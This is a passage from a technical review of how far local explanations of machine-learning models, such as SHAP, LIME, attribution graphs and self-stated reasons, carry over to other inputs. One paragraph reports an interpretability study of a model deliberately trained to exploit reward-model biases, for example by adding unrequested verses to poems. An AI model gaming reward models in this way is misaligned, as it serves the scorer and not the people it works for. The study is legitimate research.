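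The theorems establish what users can justifiably conclude from a local explanation. Someone who hears that each year adds one point at age 30, and guesses that a 40-year-old will score 20, is right about the original lender, but the explanation she was given also fits other lenders about which she would be wrong. How often such guesses are right for the models people actually train is an empirical question.

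## Measurements on trained classifiers

After proving their theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks to see whether training on real data makes their attributions easier to interpret. They considered only small changes to the explained instance, which a local explanation should describe best.

### Predicting the effect of small changes

The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. Average test accuracies were between 80 and 100 percent on the seven classification datasets.

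To measure a feature's actual effect, they made 20 copies of each example, moving that feature in even steps up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and keeping everything else fixed. They then set two tasks. The first was recourse, which means telling a person how to change her outcome. The correct answer was "raise the feature" if the network's average output was higher on the upper half of the copies than on the lower half. The second was to spot features that matter to the model, such as when checking whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray. A feature counted as mattering if moving it made the output vary more than it did for 80 percent of such movements on a reference set of 100 other examples.

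A rule turned each attribution into an answer. For recourse, the rule was to raise the feature if its attribution exceeded a threshold. For the other task, the rule counted the feature as mattering if its attribution was large enough in either direction. Testing 40 thresholds gave an ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases a rule catches against the share of false cases it wrongly flags. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful attribution gives a curve well above it.

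SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that use only information from around the instance sometimes did much better on tabular data: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the instance. They also failed in many cases, and on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient at one point to remain accurate some distance away. Their results were similar whether they moved features by as much as 50 percent of their range or as little as 1 percent.

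The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the reference input. Setting every feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, which in the tabular datasets was the feature's average. Users would have needed to know a good deal about the data and the network to predict this.

The evidence is strongest for SHAP on tabular data, where the failure appeared across different datasets and in both tasks. This confirms that it is a mistake to read a SHAP value as a direction for change. Bilodeau and colleagues note that published work on fairness has read SHAP values this way. The evidence doesn't show that the values misdescribe how an output differs from the average.

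The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, which has so little influence that the computed output often did not change at all for movements below 1 percent. People who look at a heat map of an image judge regions, which this experiment did not test. The samples were also small. With 20 examples and about ten features, each point on a curve is based on roughly 200 judgements, of which only about 40 are true cases in the second task. The sampling error on the share of true cases caught can therefore reach eight percentage points. Training ten networks doesn't remove this error, because all ten used the same 20 examples.

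### How methods choose the neighbourhood

Two settings determine the neighbourhood in which LIME fits its line: where the altered copies come from and the kernel width $\sigma$. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give LIME's default width as $\tfrac34\sqrt n$ for $n$ features and say this is too large for the fit to be truly local.

A short calculation shows how large it is. Suppose each feature has been rescaled to a standard deviation of one, and the applicant has average values on all of them. Someone drawn at random from the population then lies at a squared distance of about $n$ from her, and receives the weight

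$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{\tfrac{9}{16}\,n}\right)=e^{-16/9}\approx 0.17$$

whatever the number of features. When there are many features, hardly anyone lies much closer than that. LIME draws its copies from the whole feature space, so at the default width it fits a line to the population at large and presents it as an explanation of one applicant.

A very small width causes a different problem, which is that the explanation can change from one random draw to the next. With $\sigma=0.25$, a copy one standard deviation away has a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, so the fit depends on the few copies that happen to fall very close. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this instability.

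Later methods avoid this problem by drawing the copies directly from the intended neighbourhood. LEMON (Collaris et al., 2023) samples inside a ball around the instance, so no copies are wasted, but the user still has to choose the width.

Laugel and colleagues argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) that adjusting the neighbourhood's width is not enough, because where it is centred also matters. If an instance lies far from the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes, the model makes the same decision throughout the instance's surroundings, and a surrogate can learn little there about what would change it. They proposed centring the sample on the part of the boundary relevant to the instance.

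The lender's age model, for example, approves applicants from 35 to 55. The boundary nearest to a 44-year-old is at 35, so a surrogate fitted there implies that being older helps her. For a 46-year-old, the nearest boundary is at 55, and the surrogate implies that being older hurts him. Both surrogates describe the model correctly where they were fitted, but two applicants with nearly the same age and score receive opposite explanations. A method that used a five-year neighbourhood centred on each applicant would find only approvals.

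### What better fidelity scores measure

Researchers usually compare these methods by fidelity within a radius. They draw $m$ new inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ within a distance $r$ of the instance, and compare the model $f$ with the surrogate $g$ on them. Two common measures are the root mean squared error and the coefficient of determination:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

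where $\bar f$ is the model's average output on the same inputs. An RMSE of zero means a perfect match. An $R^2$ of 1 also means a perfect match, while zero means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average, and a negative value means that it does worse.

Shrestha and colleagues tried to improve the score by replacing LIME's straight line. Their method, HF-LIME, samples inside a ball as LEMON does, but fits a surrogate that can bend. It builds this surrogate from hinge functions such as $(a-45)_+$, which equals $a-45$ above age 45 and zero below. They tested it on five datasets and three kinds of classifier, drawing 50,000 inputs around each instance. On average its RMSE was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than LEMON's. Their results for a neural network that classifies wines from 13 measurements are typical:

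| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's error is no better than this limit at its default width and much worse at a width of 4. Part of LIME's disadvantage comes from the test, because the test inputs follow the distribution on which LEMON and HF-LIME fit their surrogates, whereas LIME samples differently. LEMON's error is 47 percent lower than LIME's even though both fit linear surrogates, which suggests that the sampling accounts for much of the gain.

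A low error can also mean that there was little to explain. For a naive Bayes classifier of breast tumours, HF-LIME's error was 0.179 at a width of 1 but 0.001 at LIME's much larger default. The most likely reason is that this classifier gives almost the same probability to every input that far from the explained instance, so a constant would match it nearly perfectly.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, rewrites it as a small neural network with soft splits instead of sharp ones, and tunes it to match the model more closely. On a network trained to predict Californian house prices, $R^2$ rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960 with the neural tree. An ordinary tree already reached 0.890, so most of that improvement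 came from using a tree instead of a linear surrogate. Averaged over eight datasets, $R^2$ was 0.51 for the linear surrogate, 0.60 for the ordinary tree and 0.75 for the neural one. The linear surrogate did better on house prices in Ames, Iowa, by 0.865 to 0.713. On images of digits, repeated runs of the neural tree agreed less with one another than repeated runs of the linear surrogate.

ABLE, the method of Khadka and colleagues, keeps a simple surrogate and changes the data used to fit it. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the instance. For each copy, it searches for a small change that reverses the model's decision, then another that restores it. The two resulting inputs lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs. Across six datasets and three types of network, its best version had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against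 0.502 for LIME.

Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood, so those two averages cover different inputs. ABLE's neighbourhood has a radius of 0.2 on rescaled features. In the credit data, which has 23 features, an input at that distance differs from the instance by only about 4 percent of a standard deviation in a typical feature. LIME had to match the model over a much larger region. The comparison shows that ABLE's surrogate is accurate very close to the instance, but not that it would beat LIME across LIME's region.

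None of these scores shows how well an explanation matches the model on inputs beyond the radius. For example, the explanation "each year adds one point" has an $R^2$ of 1 on ages 20 to 45 but −7 on ages 20 to 70.

Shrestha et al. and Khadka et al. both report results for several neighbourhood sizes. For ABLE, $R^2$ falls only from 0.908 to 0.890 as the radius grows from 0.2 to 1. But both groups fit a new surrogate for each size. To measure extrapolation error, they would have to test one fixed explanation on inputs increasingly far from the instance it explains.

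A bending surrogate can in principle describe more of the model. The age model is exactly

$$f(a)=25-(45-a)_+-(a-45)_+$$

so HF-LIME could recover all of it, provided that its samples reached past 45. If they stopped at 40, the surrogate would fit them perfectly with a straight line. And even a perfect surrogate can become misleading when someone reduces it to one number per feature. Shrestha and colleagues obtain a feature's attribution by aggregating the coefficients of its hinge functions. If this means adding them up, age gets an attribution of −2 for every applicant, including the 30-year-old whose score is rising. The fidelity score belongs to the surrogate, while the user may see only the attribution.

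### Whether an explanation carries over to other inputs

Someone who has read one explanation may want to know whether other inputs with the same explanation get the same decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) turned this question into a measure in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation of instance $x$, let $f$ now stand for the model's decision, and draw another input $x'$ from the population. They define two properties:

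$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x)\text{ holds for }x'\bigr]$$

Consistency is measured over inputs that receive the same explanation, and sufficiency over all inputs to which the explanation applies, including those that would receive a different one. Averaging either measure over the population gives a score for the whole explanation method. Both measures can include inputs at any distance from the explained instance, unlike fidelity within a radius, so they are more relevant to what a person may infer about other cases.

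The gradient scores poorly on consistency in the age model. Everyone aged 20 to 45 receives the explanation "each year adds one point". With ages spread evenly, the lender refuses 60 percent of these people and approves 40 percent. The explanation therefore has a consistency of 60 percent for the refused 30-year-old and 40 percent for an approved 40-year-old. The average over all applicants is 52 percent, which is how often two applicants picked at random receive the same decision. So knowing that two people share this explanation is no evidence that the lender treats them alike, although the explanation is correct for both.

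For an anchor, sufficiency equals precision if both use the same distribution of inputs. A gradient alone has no definite sufficiency because it doesn't specify which inputs it applies to.

Both measures depend on the population, as Dasgupta and colleagues stress. At a branch where every applicant is between 20 and 35, the gradient's consistency would be 100 percent, because the lender refuses them all.

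A high consistency score can also be uninformative. If every instance receives a unique explanation, no two explanations match, so none can fail the test. Attributions with many decimal places come close to this, so an evaluator has to round them or keep only the top few features, and that choice affects the score. SHAP has perfect consistency for another reason. Because it is complete, two inputs with identical SHAP values must have identical outputs, as the 30-year-old and the 60-year-old do. SHAP still performed close to chance on the recourse task of Bilodeau and colleagues.

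### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common criteria for faithfulness can conflict even for a single output. Infidelity compares the changes in output that an attribution predicts with the changes that occur. Comprehensiveness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Sufficiency keeps only those features and measures the fall. It is unrelated to the quantity of the same name that Dasgupta and colleagues define.

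Their proof uses a constructed model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions compete to explain it:

| Attribution | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only those two remain (lower is better) | Fall when those two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
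| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own. It scores worst on the other two criteria because the features interact, and its two highest-ranked features contribute little without the others.

A constructed example shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in trained models. Shanklin and colleagues do cite earlier tests in which several measures of image explanations did not measure the same thing. They attribute the disagreement to the explanations themselves. An explanation's list of numbers can mean that the output would change by these amounts, that these features matter most, or that the top few features are enough for the decision. Each criterion tests one of these readings, so there may be no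 single correct criterion.

On their account, a faithfulness score depends on three choices: which inputs to compare with the instance, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. The scores for HF-LIME and ABLE differ in the first two, so comparing an RMSE from one paper with an $R^2$ from the other can't show which method is more faithful. Both scores are also averages, which can look good even if the surrogate is badly wrong in one part of the neighbourhood. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another needs to state all three choices.

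The choice can affect what a refused applicant learns. American lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting them with a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit add 4 points to her risk score together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so if the notice lists only two reasons, they will be the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

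## Explanations of single outputs from language models

For a language model, the instance is a prompt and the output is text, which the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prompts have no fixed list of features, so it is hard to say how far apart two prompts are or where an explanation's neighbourhood ends. Extrapolation error and the coverage gap also occur here, but the explanations can be diagrams of the computation behind an output, reasons the model generates as text, or labels for the model's internal parts.

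### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic build these graphs. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

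Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder. They call its units features, though these are parts of the computation and not inputs like age or income. If $x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^{\ell}$ and the substitute's version $\hat y^{\ell}$ of the MLP's output are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

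JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat y^{\ell}$ towards the real MLP's output and penalises using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

If the substitute always matched the model, it would explain the whole model. In a smaller 18-layer test model, however, the best version chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They add the exact error that it makes on that prompt at each layer, and they hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they take on that prompt. The corrected version, which they call the local replacement model, reproduces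 the original output exactly. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds, so the input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$h_t=\sum_{s}a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph to $t$ from a source $s$, which can be an earlier feature, a token in the prompt or an error term. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

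Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

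### Why a graph describes only one prompt

The corrections that make the graph exact on one prompt can make it less accurate on another. Suppose an MLP contributes 10 units to some quantity on the explained prompt and the transcoder gives 8, so the error term adds 2. On another prompt, the true contribution might be 5 and the transcoder's output 9. Adding the same correction would give 11, which is further from 5 than the uncorrected 9.

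Fixing the attention patterns has a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" raising the probability of "Sally", but not why attention moved information from that position. In simpler models, the reason is that the earlier "Sally" also followed the word "Aunt". Someone relying on the graph would have no reason to expect a different answer if the prompt ended in "Uncle". Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

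Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. Like a gradient, an attribution graph doesn't show how far from that point it holds, so applying it to a different prompt risks an extrapolation error.

Their accuracy tests don't establish such a range either. They switched off individual features and found that the graph's measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. The local replacement model also predicted the direction of a disturbance fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. These experiments altered the model's internal state while it processed the same prompt, so they test whether the graph describes that computation. A graph could pass them all without applying to any other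 prompt.

### What a set of graphs leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there, they write, the findings capture only a small part of the mechanisms at work. They call the examples existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say their selection is undoubtedly biased by what their tools can detect. These examples are a limited basis for judging the model, because it may handle the prompts with unreadable graphs differently.

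When Lindsey and colleagues studied poetry, for example, Haiku activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. A reader who saw only the "rabbit" graph would not know that Haiku may not always plan its rhymes.

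Some mechanisms also appear to extend well beyond one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore make the three computations look less similar than they are.

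In a more surprising case of reuse, one feature active on the prompt "36+59=" responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They found this use by looking at other texts that activated the feature, because the graph for "36+59=" does not show it.

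Features aren't always reused across prompts, though. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew larger. A graph for one of the twelve prompts would identify features that favour "during", but Haiku would reach the same word through different features on some of the other eleven.

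### Joining explanations from several prompts

An explanation can cover more than a single prompt if researchers fix a set of prompts in advance. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Across all possible text, these weights are hard to interpret because many connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. When the researchers kept only the features active on at least ten of the sums, most of the connections made sense. The resulting diagram applies to this set of sums, but for most tasks, no one can list every input.

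*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for different phrasings of the same fact. It gives each feature $i$ a score $\Phi_i(p)$ on each of $m$ phrasings $p$, and pools the scores with a power mean:

$$\mathrm{MPD}_i=\left(\frac1m\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ determines which features rank highly. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With $\rho=\tfrac12$, the pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, so the widely shared feature ranks first. With $\rho=2$, they are 1 and 2, so the other feature ranks first. *Circuit-Diff* also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions under different phrasings. This reduces noise but can hide that the model handles some phrasings differently.

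The same danger arises when researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model responsible for a whole task. They usually calculate how much each connection matters on every example and average the results. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaging can merge different mechanisms without any sign of it. They measure a circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 means it favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

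One experiment mixed arithmetic with a task in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the circuit for arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on the boxes. The circuit for the boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit computed from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, but only 28 percent of this mixed circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the high scores could easily conclude that the model had one mechanism for both tasks.

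Rai and colleagues then varied prompts within a single task, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether the circuit for one variant worked about as well on the other as that variant's own circuit. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7, so 172 of the 272 transfers (63 percent) succeeded. Some failures were large. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. By contrast, in a task that only required continuing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

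Other work also finds that circuits depend on wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the circuits GPT-2 small uses for one task fall into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), few neurons recurred across the examples of a task. Circuits made of larger components did recur, but they overlapped so much between tasks that removing one task's circuit harmed performance on other tasks as much as on that one. However, comparing the parts of two circuits can exaggerate the difference between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the connections two circuits had in common acted at similar token positions, even when the circuits came from different groups of inputs.

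Grouping prompts before averaging avoids some of these problems. Rai and colleagues cluster examples by which connections matter on each one, then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a circuit for every prompt and then clusters the circuits. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while those of another small model, Pythia, depended more on small changes in wording.

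A clustering can only include mechanisms that occur in the collected prompts, so it reduces the coverage gap but doesn't eliminate it. Collecting more graphs helps, but each one takes a person a long time to read. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the parts of graphs automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label them and suggests that this could allow a search over many prompts. Its evidence comes from one model, one annotator and a small set of fairly simple tasks.

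### Reasons that a model states

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The stated reason is easy to read and is often a general rule, which encourages the user to apply it to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual simulatability, a test of whether this works. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answers to related questions.

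In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, that people there don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no" to that question. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, yet a reader who extrapolated from it to a closely related question would predict the wrong answer.

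Chen and colleagues use language models to generate related questions, and discard those for which the explanation implies no answer. Let $C^*$ be the remaining set, $h(x')$ the answer that a person infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. The two measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1\bigl[h(x')=o_{x'}\bigr],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\mathbb E\bigl[\alpha(x',x'')\bigr]$$

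Here $\alpha$ is the similarity of two different questions drawn from $C^*$. Precision is the share of correct predictions, and generality is high if the explanation allows predictions about very different questions. These measures resemble the precision and coverage of an anchor, but an anchor's rule defines which inputs it covers, whereas each reader has to decide which questions a stated reason covers. Three people judged every question in the factual task and agreed only moderately.

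That task consisted of yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses to a post, precision ranged from 85 to 93 percent, with GPT-4 used in place of the human judges. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written after it.

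Chen and colleagues found that people could not identify precise explanations, meaning those that correctly predicted the model's other answers, by how good they seemed. Annotators rated explanations for factual correctness and coherence, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was about 0.01. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.39, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result. Explanations that applied to more varied questions did not tend to be more precise either. Users who trust an explanation because it seems sensible are therefore relying on a quality that was almost unrelated to precision in these tests.

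A precision of 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, though. If most of the related questions have the same answer as the original, a person can predict well by repeating that answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues tested predictions only with explanations, and adds a phase without explanations.

### Evidence that stated reasons help

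Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made the same comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are their accuracies without and with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

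$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

An improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, for example, is a normalised gain of one third, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

A model's own explanations also predicted its answers better than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The result is good evidence that the reasons a model states have some connection to what it does.

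However, the similar questions differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Mayne and colleagues deliberately kept them close, because predicting answers to distant questions would also require knowing the model's other beliefs. They report that varying the maximum distance didn't change their conclusions, but their main result covers only questions close to the original. It supports using a stated reason to predict the model's answer about a nearly identical patient, but is weak evidence about a different disease or a question in another form.

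Even within that neighbourhood, some explanations were badly misleading. For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

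Across the datasets, though, most such errors didn't involve protected characteristics. When models predicted income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task, rather than concealing a social bias.

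*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of both stated reasons and tests of them. A model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice. Mayne and colleagues took one output per question, so some of the failures they recorded may be due to chance. If a model gives its usual answer to a question nine times out of ten, even a perfect explanation can't correctly predict a single run more than 90 percent of the time.

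A stated reason can also predict outputs well while misdescribing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the same prompt showed one path estimating that the sum was near 92 and another determining that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. Someone who believed the stated method would still predict Haiku's answer to every sum it gets right. They would go wrong only in predicting which sums Haiku gets wrong, because errors in the estimate differ from forgotten carries.

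### Labels taken from the strongest examples

Attribution graphs are readable only because people or language models have labelled the features in them. To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts, find the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. The label then appears in graphs for other prompts, as if it described the feature on every input.

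When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check their labels against every possible input, and they found that labels based on text examples were unreliable. One feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but from the examples they had labeled it a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 fit the correct label and 1,000 fit the mistaken one. The examples fit both labels, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the texts. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusals of harmful requests, where nobody can list all the inputs.

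The choice of texts can entirely change a feature's apparent meaning. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that what a direction inside BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to represent depended on the dataset that supplied the examples. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Lindsey and colleagues report a more recent case, in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional study. In ordinary training text, one feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the study or its biases, so anyone labelling it from those texts would have said it represented that subject.

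Lindsey and colleagues then tried 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant. The feature was active on all 100, but on only one without that format. Suppressing this and related features made the model less likely to show some of the biased behaviour, such as adding an unrequested verse to a poem, so the activity in conversations affected the model's output. The original label was accurate for the texts it was based on, but it was wrong for conversations because those texts left them out. This is a coverage gap in the examples, and a person who relies on the label to interpret a conversation also makes an extrapolation error.

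Automatic checks of labels may not detect this. Franco and colleagues had a language model write labels for the signals that pass between parts of three small models, using the strongest examples from a general collection of text. They then tested whether a language-model judge accepted each label more often for the strongest examples than for random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the signals passed, compared with 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. A label for sums ending in 5 might well pass such a test, since it fits the strongest examples and few random passages. The signals in the study came from sentences about people giving things to one another, and the test didn't check whether the labels were right for those sentences.

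A better check is to write prompts on which competing labels make different predictions. The sum 7+8 would have exposed the mistaken label, because its answer ends in 5 but it doesn't involve a 6 or a 9. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that measures features on prompts with varied concepts and groups the features by their responses. But someone still has to think of the right variation. Prompts that varied only the subject matter would have left the reward-model feature with its narrow label, because the feature was activated by the format of a conversation.

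## Experiments on whether people can predict the model elsewhere

The theorems don't rule out that people can predict a trained model well after reading a few local explanations, because real models may be more regular than the worst cases. Researchers test this by having participants study some of a model's outputs, usually with explanations, and then predict its outputs on new inputs. In most of these experiments, the explanations improved predictions slightly or not at all. Some explanations also made people feel better able to predict the model without making them so.

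### How a prediction test works

*ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept-based explanations, describes the three phases that a prediction test usually has. Participants first read a description of the task. They then study examples with the model's outputs and sometimes local explanations. Finally, they predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and their score is the share they get right.

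Participants have to predict the model's output, which may differ from the correct answer. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who always knows the correct answer and gives it as their prediction will be right about the model 90 percent of the time without having learned anything about it.

The choice of test inputs matters just as much. The loan officer's rule that each year adds one point correctly predicts every decision for applicants aged 20 to 55, but only 70 percent of decisions for applicants aged 20 to 70. In that wider range, someone who had seen no explanation and always predicted a refusal would predict 60 percent correctly.

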